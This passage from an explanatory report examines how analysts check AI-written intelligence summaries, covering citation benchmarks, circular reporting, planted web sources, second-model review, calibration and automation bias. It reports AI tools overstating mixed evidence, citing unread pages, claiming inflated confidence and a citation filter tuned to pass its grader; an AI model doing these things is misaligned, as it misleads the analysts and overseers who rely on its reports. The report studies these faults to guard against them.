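Some of the spread comes from the scoring. With half credit for partial support, the *OpenBioRQ* result would be about 61 percent, within the range the human assessors found. Onweller and colleagues gave no partial credit, and they applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model would lose points for the earlier sentences even if the citation was intended only for the last one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* quotes two other benchmarks, an earlier one in which accuracy ran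 from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search, and a newer one in which the best system reached only 65 percent for citation quality.

The test results are more consistent on how little a working link proves. For the commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links that Onweller and colleagues tested led to a live page, and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. An analyst who only checks that a link opens a real report about the port therefore learns very little about whether the report supports the claim. To check that, she has to find the sentence in the report that makes the claim.

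The evidence on longer searches is mixed. When Onweller and colleagues let two models make 150 tool calls instead of two, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mixed up facts from the many pages they had read. But *ReportBench* (2025) found that statements by Google's Deep Research agent matched their cited sources more often than those by the underlying Gemini model, 73 percent against 59, and that the agent produced about fifteen times as many cited statements. Whether extra searching helps or harms may depend on how the agent is built. This matters for tools like Agent Network, which are supposed to search all the time.

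There are fewer recent measurements of recall. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports that in the 2024 NIST contest, human judges gave one entry built on GPT-4o a precision of 70 percent but a recall of only 45 percent, which means many of its sentences lacked adequate support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which GPT-4o with web search left about 30 percent of its statements unsupported. Both results are dated, since GPT-4o has had several successors. Recall can also be higher than precision. *O-Researcher* (2026) lists a recall of 99 percent and a precision of 31 percent for Perplexity's research agent on another benchmark, which can happen when a system attaches many citations to each sentence and few of them are needed.

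All of these tests used public documents. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon or the CIA has tested its own tools this way on classified reports.

### Faithful sentences, misleading summaries

A summary can score 100 percent on both measures and still mislead, because neither measure accounts for what the summary leaves out. The NIST contest therefore also used lists of facts that a good answer had to contain. Language models drafted the lists, and NIST's assessors edited them. In 2025 the assessors graded 20 entries by hand, and the best conveyed 39 percent of these facts within a 400-word limit. When a language model did the final grading, the same entry got 48 percent, so automatic graders can be too generous.

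*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human writers with five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at summarising novels, science papers, legal texts and other material. Three raters scored each summary on five-point scales without knowing who had written it. The human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points, while GPT and Claude scored higher than the human writers on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. These gaps are modest, and an analyst summarising forty reports before a morning briefing may do worse than the human writers in the study. Still, the models did best on coherence, which is easy to see, and worse on faithfulness, which takes work to check.

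*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of misleading selection. The paper defines smoothing as turning mixed evidence into a conclusion that is firmer or broader than the evidence allows. The researchers took the main conclusions from each AI-written report and sent two agents through the documents it cited, one to look for support and the other to look for exceptions and contrary findings. A model then compared each conclusion with everything the agents found and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially misleading.

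On one of the four sets of questions, 27 percent of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. Severe cases, which scored 4 or 5, made up 2, 4 and 35 percent respectively. The scores depend on a model's judgment, but the contrary evidence was in documents that the reports had cited. One cause may be that the systems don't read enough. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited.

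A model that often adds unsupported claims to its summaries may do better at avoiding selective reporting, so an agency can't judge a tool on one fault by testing it for the other. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 baseline pairs of model-written summaries of clinical trials on several kinds of faithfulness. All three models regularly added claims that the annotator could not trace to the trial record. They did better on selective reporting, averaging 2.71 out of 3, though they tended to make the results look favourable.

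### When three reports are really one

Circular reporting changes the analyst's estimate more than most readers expect. Suppose she starts with a 20 percent chance that the warehouse holds missiles. Three written reports then arrive, from the human source, the ally and a local news site. Each report is four times as likely to arrive if the missiles are there as if they are not.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 20 percent chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 4. If all three reports come from the driver, only the first changes the odds. Once he has told his story, the ally and the news site will repeat it whether or not it is true, so the analyst learns nothing new about the warehouse from hearing it again.

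| Separate origins behind the reports | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | ¼ × 4 × 4 × 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two | ¼ × 4 × 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One | ¼ × 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

American intelligence analysts call a 94 percent probability "very likely" and a 50 percent probability a "roughly even chance". The same three documents can support either phrase, depending on their origins, which the documents may not mention. The satellite image does have a separate origin. If it also multiplied the odds by four, a generous estimate because the trailers might be carrying pipe, the driver and the image together would bring the probability to 80 percent.

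Real cases are often less clear-cut. The ally may have questioned the driver a second time or sent someone to look at the yard. Its report would then add some evidence, and the right factor would lie between 1 and 4. The analyst has to know what the ally did to choose that factor, but has no reason to ask if the summary reads "three sources report."

AI search tools often make this mistake. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers given to real users by a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. All of the answers had passed an automatic check for correctness, yet 33 percent cited several web pages that went back to a single origin. In a further 12.5 percent, the assistant had retrieved conflicting evidence but didn't mention it. The study covers only one search assistant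 on the open web, and the rate for classified reporting is not public. That rate could be higher, because intelligence services protect their sources by not identifying them.

### Planted and machine-written material

An adversary may want the analyst to believe in the missiles, or to waste weapons on a pipe store. It can plant the story where collectors will pick it up, on websites, in social media posts or with someone who talks to a foreign service, without breaking into her agency's computers. Retrieval ranks by relevance, so a false page written about exactly this warehouse will rank well, and several such pages can look like confirmation. Language models make this easier because they can retell one story in many wordings, and software that finds copies by matching text may then fail to connect them.

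Machine-written pages already reach AI search tools in large numbers, mostly for commercial reasons. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through a program that detects AI-written text, which classed about 16 percent of them as machine-written. Such detectors make mistakes, and a machine-written page can be accurate. The paper also cites earlier research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' software more often than sites that spread misinformation do, which makes the sources available to these tools worse even without an adversary's involvement.

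An agency's own tools can also add machine-written text to its document store. Hughes and colleagues warned that uncertainty builds up when one model's output becomes another's input. For example, a tool summarises the driver's report, loses the word "probably" and saves the summary in the store. Another analyst's search later returns the report and the summary as two documents that agree. The driver's story now counts twice, even though nobody has lied or planted anything, and the second version is more certain than the first.

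### Ways of keeping the trail

The simplest remedy is to link each sentence to a source, as the contest's systems had to do, though someone still has to check the links. How often a system cites sources is also a poor guide to its quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of the six chatbots tested but ranked third for accuracy, while GPT-5 ranked second for citing and fifth for accuracy. Six chatbots are too few to prove that citation frequency and accuracy are unrelated.

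Developers can automate part of the checking by having a second model compare each sentence with its citation and remove those that fail, but the resulting scores may overstate how well the remaining sentences are supported. *Insider Knowledge* describes a filter of this kind that raised a system's support score from 83 to 99 percent in one part of the 2025 contests, where the official grader was a similar model. In another contest, where human assessors did the grading, the variants scored between 59 and 80 percent. The filter had partly learned to pass sentences that the grader would accept. Abbas and colleagues found a different weakness in standard checking programs, which did no better than chance at telling which answers came from the model's memory.

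Quoted passages are stronger than links. Some tools already provide them, and Onweller and colleagues mention an Anthropic feature that points to the exact characters in a document that a statement draws on. Simple text matching can confirm that a quotation occurs in the report, without any judgment by a model. The source's hedges also survive if the quotation includes them. But an accurate quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the next sentence, and quotations take longer to read than a summary, which loses some of the time saved.

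Showing that two reports share an origin takes a lineage record, because links and quotations don't reveal it. The record stores where each report came from and what people and software did to it afterwards. Robert Dover, a professor at the University of Hull, writes in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, about "provenance by design", in which every phase of an assessment has a log that others can test. With such records, software could count origins instead of documents. It could also give the driver a code, so that readers could see that two reports depend on the same person without learning who he is.

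But if the ally won't name its source, the lineage record has to list the report's origin as unknown, and the tool must not treat an unknown origin as an independent one. Models can help guess whether reports are independent. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model that gave the right overall verdict on 84 percent of their test cases, which covered independence, conflicts and several other questions about evidence. A much larger model got 87 percent right. Both models judged from the documents they were given, though, and if two reports have a common source that was carefully hidden, there may be no trace of it in the text.

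Confidence markings need similar treatment. Designers can keep the source grade, the probability and the level of confidence in fixed fields and have ordinary software copy them next to each sentence, rather than rely on the model to repeat "probably" or "C3". This works well when a sentence rests on one report. When a sentence combines the driver's C3 account with an ungraded allied report, no formula gives the right grade for the combination, so a person has to decide the grade.

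Telling the model to be careful is easier but less dependable. Belem and colleagues found that such instructions reduced changes in certainty but did not eliminate them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), asking older models for accurate summaries made them overgeneralise more, although the summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Specific questions may work better than general instructions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses a checking model that answers six questions about certainty, including whether the summary has dropped a "may" and whether it still attributes each claim to the right source. Narrow questions also help when a model reads the original reports. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a study in which GPT-4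 Turbo answered eight set questions about journal articles with 86 to 98 percent accuracy. If a tool first records how many trailers the image shows, and on what date, the analyst can compare that record with the report line by line.

Researchers have yet to combine all of these remedies. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on tools for analysing public information, found no study in which a language model fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which requires traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreements between sources and review by an analyst. People still have to do the remaining work. Hughes and colleagues warned that checking a model's output by hand could use up the time the model had saved, and Dover does not expect the tools to save labour in the short to medium term.

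## How analysts check what a model tells them

Suppose a model answers the question about the warehouse in three sentences, each with a citation: "Human and allied reporting independently confirm that the building holds missiles. Long crates arrived at night twice in March, and imagery shows missile trailers in the yard. The building very likely stores missiles." Before the analyst uses this text, she has to check how much of it the reports support.

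American analysts' methods for checking what a model tells them are mostly secret. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI tools give them. No agency is confirmed to prescribe a fixed procedure. The procedure below applies existing American standards for analysis to the faults that summaries tend to have.

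### A full check of the warehouse summary

The analyst first splits the text into single claims, because one wrong detail is easy to miss in a sentence that is mostly right. In *GauntletScore* (2026), Hobbs and Hinson test a claim checker that their company sells. On long news articles, it correctly judged 15 claims that a simpler checker got wrong, eight of them because it read a summary one sentence at a time. Software can also split the text, but what counts as one claim varies by model. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o found an average of 22 claims per article, while five other models found 14 to 16.

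Next the analyst ranks the claims by how much the assessment would change if each were false. It would hardly change if the crates came once instead of twice, but it would have one fewer independent source if the ally's report depends on the driver. The table lists the claims in this order, with the final judgment last because it depends on the others.

| Claim in the summary | What she finds | What she does |
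|---|---|---|
| The allied report is independent | The ally's source is the same driver | Counts the two reports as one |
| Imagery shows missile trailers | Two covered trailers, long enough for missiles or pipe | Removes the word "missile" |
| Long crates arrived at night twice in March | One driver's account, graded C3 | Attributes it to the driver and adds the grade |
| An allied service reports missiles | It does, without qualification | Keeps it, but gives it no extra weight |
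| The building very likely stores missiles | No report contains this judgment | Makes the judgment again herself |

She fills in the middle column by opening each cited report, finding the sentence behind the claim and reading what surrounds it. This goes faster if the tool meets two of the conditions McMahon set: it gives citations that let the analyst recreate the finding, and it puts quotation marks around any wording taken directly from a source.

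The reports alone may not settle whether two sources are independent. The analyst may have to ask the collectors whether the driver is also the ally's source, and the ally may take days to answer or may refuse. The Cipher Brief's article describes how an analyst gets a machine-made connection in seconds and then waits hours or days for someone to validate the sourcing. If no answer comes, the analyst in this case cannot treat the ally's report as independent confirmation.

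She then searches for evidence against the main claim, using words that are not in the model's summary. "Pipe", "steel" and the street address are better search terms here than "missile". She can also look for what the files would contain if the building held only pipe, such as invoices, records of daytime deliveries or an entry in a business register. She finds the pipe merchant's record, which the first search had ranked too low to include.

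Finally, she restates the probability and her confidence in it. If she started with a 20 percent chance of missiles, the driver's story raised it to 50 percent under the assumptions used earlier for circular reporting. Suppose that if the building holds missiles, the trailers are twice as likely to be there and the merchant's record is half as likely to exist. These factors cancel out, and the probability stays at 50 percent. She changes the model's "very likely" to "a roughly even chance", with low confidence.

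McMahon also wants a tool's assumptions to change when new information contradicts them. She can test this by adding the merchant's record to the file and asking again. If the answer is still "very likely", the model has either ignored the record or given it no weight.

### What a full check costs

Suppose a summary makes 40 claims, each with an independent 3 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.97^40, or about 30 percent, so the chance of at least one error is about 70 percent. At three minutes per claim, checking them all takes two hours.

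Checking a random sample is quicker, but it doesn't show that the whole summary is free of errors. The figures below are based on the assumption that the analyst recognises every error she looks at.

| Claims checked | Time | Chance of finding an error | Chance that an error remains among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 1 hour | 46% | 46% |
| 30 | 1½ hours | 60% | 26% |
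| 40 | 2 hours | 70% | 0% |

If she checks ten claims and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the summary contains an error falls only from 70 to 60 percent. Random samples help estimate a tool's average error rate over many summaries. For a single summary, she is better off spending the half hour on the ten claims that matter most, since an error in one of the other thirty would do less damage.

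The 3 percent is a low assumption, because most tests of citations found far more unsupported statements. Errors also tend to cluster. A model that misreads one report may get five claims wrong at once, which makes a random check more likely to find one of them.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 162 members of the public checked answers that an AI tool had supposedly extracted from science news articles. Thirty percent of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group checked them using the full article, another using three retrieved passages, and a third using a language model's explanation of the answer.

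| What people saw | Seconds per correct decision | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated from the averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 72% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 | 65% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 87% | 41% |

Checking 40 claims at 46 seconds each would take about half an hour. Checking intelligence reports should take longer, because each answer in this test came from one short article and nobody had to trace a source or search for contrary evidence. Showing people the relevant passages saved time without making them miss more errors, but it also led them to reject more correct answers. Explanations saved the most time, but people who read them missed more than half of the wrong answers. People judged answers that combined several parts of the article most accurately when they had the full text. An analyst's tool should therefore show the relevant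 passages first and keep the whole report one click away.

### Asking the model to check itself

The quickest check is to ask the model whether its summary is right, but models often fail to correct their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors presented either as their own output or as someone else's. The correction rate was an average of 64.5 percent lower when the error was presented as their own, and 41.4 percent lower for Claude Sonnet 4. Starting the model's reply with a phrase that typically introduces a correction removed most of this gap, so the models were able to correct their own errors but often didn't.

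One possible check is to paste a model's summary into a new conversation as if another person had written it, though the gain may be small. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 Korean texts and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Reviews in a new conversation scored slightly better than reviews in the original one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Asking for a second review in the same conversation lowered the share of errors found from 28 to 23 percent.

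*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models that checked and corrected their own reasoning fixed more answers than they broke, but over repeated rounds they became worse at recognising answers that were already correct. One round of self-checking is worth the few seconds it takes, but it will not find evidence the model missed unless the model also searches again.

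### Asking a second model

A different model might find errors that the first one missed. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (57 percent), compared with 43 percent for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found about a fifth of the errors in a typical review.

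Different models miss many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got legal questions wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

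Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 4 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to 8.8 percent. Halving the correlation would lower it to 6.4 percent, while halving both error rates instead would lower it to 3.7 percent. An analyst who can choose her second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about which company made it.

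Gorbett and colleagues found similar results in 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, but with another type the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

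Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to judging whether a report supports a claim. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one set of sentences and better on the other two.

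Disagreement between models is more useful. At least one of 15 models correctly answered 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent and the best single model on 90.5 percent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that at least one model correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions, although all the models missed the same 5 percent or so of a set of mathematics problems. If two models disagree about the trailers, the analyst should open the image report first. She still needs to check any claim that matters, even if the models agree on it.

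An analyst can also give each model, separately, a claim and its opposite, such as "the report supports two independent sources" and "the report supports only one". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, this method exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the data. The method can't detect a model that is consistently wrong.

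### Automated claim checkers

The best programs for checking claims against a source text had a balanced accuracy of about 79.5 percent on the main public leaderboard in November 2026. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a program accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing would score 50 percent. Hobbs and Hinson's product, which combines three models, accepts 82 percent of supported claims and catches 77 percent of unsupported ones.

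At those rates, a claim checker would flag about eight claims in the 40-claim summary, and about seven of them would be sound. Checking all eight would take 24 minutes and leave a 24 percent chance of an error among the other claims, compared with 60 percent after half an hour of random checks. This makes a claim checker the best shortcut for deciding where to look. But if seven out of eight warnings are false, an analyst may start to ignore them.

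The benefit shrinks on long articles with summaries of several sentences, the part of the test closest to an intelligence file. The product had the best score on the leaderboard for these articles, but it caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims. At that rate, a 40 percent chance of an error would remain.

Links and quotations can't show that two reports share an origin, and neither can a claim checker that sees one report at a time. Hobbs and Hinson's product is designed to count evidence with a shared origin only once, but the benchmark barely tested this feature because it supplied one source text per claim.

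### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Analysts can ask a model how confident it is in an answer, but the number it gives can be too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98 percent, while about 82 percent of its answers were correct. An analyst who trusted that number would write "almost certain" where the standard American terms for probability justified only "very likely." The stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly matched its accuracy when the evidence was easy to find, and was slightly too high when the evidence was buried.

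Models differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy, so a general rule is hard to give. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best at judging its own accuracy. Two models did better at this than the human tester. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence grew as tasks became harder, which is when an analyst most needs a warning. The stated confidence of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, matched their accuracy more closely. An agency could use a model's stated confidence if it first measured, on its own kind of reports, how often the model is right when it claims 90 percent confidence, and repeated the measurement whenever the model changed.

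Another shortcut is to ask a model the same question many times and trust its most frequent answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on 77 percent of difficult science questions, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models answer far more such questions correctly, but a smaller check on later Claude models showed similar overconfidence.

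Running the model repeatedly removes random errors but can't correct errors that come from its training or from the documents it received. If the search returns the driver's report and the ally's report but no business record, all fifty runs on those passages may wrongly describe two witnesses.

### Structured techniques with a model

Intelligence analysts have long used structured techniques to keep themselves from settling on the first plausible explanation. In analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists several explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the warehouse, the matrix might look like this:

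| Evidence | Missiles | Ordinary pipe store | Pipe store, with a planted story about missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's account of long crates at night | Consistent | Inconsistent, if merchants deliver by day | Consistent |
| Two long covered trailers | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Business record of a pipe merchant | Inconsistent, unless the firm is a cover | Consistent | Consistent |

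The trailers fit all three explanations, so they don't help the analyst choose between them. No evidence counts against the planted story, which shows a weakness of the method, because deception can be made to fit almost any evidence. The analyst still has to judge how likely it is that someone would go to this trouble.

A model can fill in such a matrix in seconds, but the matrix may have the same faults as the model's summary. For example, the model might give the ally's report its own row, or leave out the pipe store because its search missed the business record. The finished table would look just as rigorous, so the analyst has to check its cells just as they would check the claims in a summary.

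There is little public evidence on how well models do this. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, lists analysis of competing hypotheses, checks of assumptions and "what if" analysis among the skills for models. According to McMahon, a tool that meets the American standard on alternatives must also state the assumptions behind each alternative and explain why it is less persuasive than the main judgment. An analyst can use that explanation to spot an alternative that the model included only to dismiss.

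It may be safer for the analyst to write the hypotheses herself, so that her own ideas come before the model's. In *GroundWork* (2026), a prototype for arguing from documents, she writes two competing judgments about the next five years, then uses the software to test both against the files. The developers assessed the prototype with worked scenarios and experts' comments, so it is unknown whether it improves analysts' judgments.

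Forecasts could provide a firmer test, since people can later compare them with events. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that combining forecasting methods with structured techniques would improve analysts' judgments about the future. An agency could have some analysts fill in the matrices themselves and others start from a model's version, then score both groups' forecasts.

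Proposals from inside the US intelligence community in 2026 would also keep human reasoning central to analysis. They would require mechanisms for dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis, training for analysts on fabrication and overconfidence, and logs for reviewing mistakes. Analysts would have to disclose what AI contributed and which prompts they used. The proposals recommend using several models alongside human judgment, so that analysts don't all reach the same conclusions. Because models share many errors, the human judgment will probably add more variety than the extra models.

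### What trials with analysts would have to measure

Most of these figures come from tests of software or from members of the public. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found that none of the papers it reviewed measured whether AI support makes decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated. It describes one evaluation that came closer to analysts' daily work, in which models could write structured drafts while sorting and searching information about cyber threats, but none produced reports that analysts would accept on complex questions such as who was behind an attack.

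Irons and colleagues point out that professionals who care about the quality of their data may be less inclined to accept a model's explanations. Experience could also make analysts less careful, if someone who has seen a hundred good summaries stops opening the reports. Researchers could settle this with a trial in which they give working analysts the same file, plant errors of each kind in the summary, and record what the analysts catch and how long it takes. They would also need a comparison group without the tool.

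In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) studied how the service combines information from several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. They argue that analysts who know the limits of a system's training data can anticipate its errors. For instance, an analyst who knows that her tool was trained on few business records from a port will search for them herself.

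Warren and colleagues also warn about "tool fatigue" and advise the Air Force to be selective, choosing tools that fit existing work and need less training. This applies to checking aids too, since a claim checker, a second model and a confidence score that each open in a separate window could take up the time they were meant to save.

### Whether junior analysts lose skill

Every step of the full check depends on the analyst's own knowledge. She needs to know that a pipe merchant would normally take deliveries by day, that this ally rarely names its sources, and which words a contrary report might use. Analysts have traditionally learned such things by reading raw reports and having senior colleagues criticize their drafts. The CIA's planned AI coworkers would take over some of the sorting and drafting. If junior analysts also ask a model questions instead of a mentor, they get less practice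 defending a judgment to someone who knows the subject.

Defense One (2026) cites an Air Force Research Laboratory paper which found that wide use of language models can make users think more alike by reinforcing dominant styles and displacing other reasoning strategies. That would hurt intelligence analysis, which relies on dissent, but it is a separate problem from loss of skill. Warren and colleagues describe loss of skill only as a potential result of adopting AI. They recommend that the Air Force plan for it, for example by building datasets on which analysts can practise recognising useful information.

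The argument against this worry is that checking is good training. A junior who opens forty reports to test forty claims, traces two of them to the same driver and finds the merchant's record has practised much of the craft, perhaps on more cases than she would have seen otherwise. Irons and colleagues' results offer limited support, since people who saw only retrieved passages caught wrong answers about as well as those who had the full article. But that experiment took 17 minutes on average, which is too short to detect a loss of skill that happens over months or years.

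Both arguments depend on what agencies do with the time the tools save. If juniors use it for checking, they may learn as much as before, but if managers ask for three times as many papers, nobody will have two hours to check forty claims. Ellison (2026) argues in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* for training analysts in how AI works. Training can teach a junior that models drop caveats, but she also needs to know the port well enough to notice when one is missing. Agencies could protect that knowledge by having new analysts write some assessments without a model. They could also compare those papers over several years to see whether the analysts' skill was growing or fading.

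## Why people accept wrong recommendations

An analyst can know how to check a summary fully and still skip the check because the summary reads well, the last fifty were fine, and her briefing is in an hour. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine misses. People also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, which is rejecting output that is correct. How often people make each mistake affects how well any rule that puts a person in charge of a machine's output will work.

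### Two forms of automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, describes two forms. In an error of commission, people act on incorrect advice, as when the analyst copies the phrase "missile trailers" from a summary without opening the satellite image. In an error of omission, people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the analyst never looks for a pipe merchant because the summary doesn't mention one.

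*From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as how often a person's final decision agrees with the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance as how often the decision contradicts the AI when it is right. But someone who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, so an experiment also needs to measure how people do without the AI. Suppose 60 of 100 analysts who read the AI's summary wrongly write "missile trailers", and so do 25 of 100 who see only the image. The summary then accounts for 35 of the 60 errors.

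Researchers get this baseline either by giving a separate group no tool or by having each person answer alone, see the advice and then decide whether to change the answer. The second method shows whose minds the advice changed, but it can't measure omissions because people examine the problem for themselves before they see the advice. To test for omissions, researchers could leave the merchant's record in the file but out of the summary, then compare how many analysts find it with and without the tool. Most of the experiments below test only wrong advice, although omissions are a common fault of summaries.

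### When a person with a tool does worse than a person alone

A simple formula gives the error rate of a person and a machine together. Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the person catches, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. The share of final answers that are wrong is then

E = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The formula applies to yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. Suppose the analyst catches 30 percent of the machine's errors, rejects 2 percent of its correct outputs, and would be wrong 15 percent of the time without the machine.

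| Setting | Machine errors she lets through | Correct outputs she rejects | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar port, machine wrong 10% of the time | 7% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| New port, machine wrong 25% of the time | 17.5% | 1.5% | 19% |

The tool nearly halves her errors at the familiar port but increases them at the new one. It makes her less accurate once its own error rate passes about 19 percent. She may not notice, because the summaries look the same at both ports. To bring her error rate back down to 15 percent at the new port, she would have to catch 46 percent of the tool's errors instead of 30 percent.

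The share of errors the analyst catches also depends on the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If a better model cuts the machine's error rate from 10 to 5 percent and the analyst, reassured, stops catching errors altogether, the final error rate still falls, from 8.8 to 6.9 percent. But if she then works the same way at the new port, where the machine is wrong 25 percent of the time, the final error rate rises to 26.5 percent. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of ways to help people supervise AI, concludes that it is difficult to give people useful help when they know the system is usually, but not always, right.

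### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

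In most rounds, a team member then offered advice, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. They also scored each participant's background in AI and estimated how it affected the chance of switching after the algorithm's advice.

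| Background in AI | Switching at the lowest score | Highest rate of switching | Switching at the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from news and conversation | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, from programming and using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI were the most willing to follow the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds for military staff, a short introduction to AI could make complete beginners rely on it more, and only longer training would make them more careful.

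However, the table doesn't show who judged best. The advice was right or wrong at random, so switching was sometimes a mistake and sometimes a correction, and experts who rarely switched may have been discerning or stubborn. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 people counted as experts, meaning they answered both quiz questions correctly.

Other results suggest that people judge human and machine advisers by different standards. Participants switched their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but if the adviser was still being tested, they followed the algorithm more readily than the human. They also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

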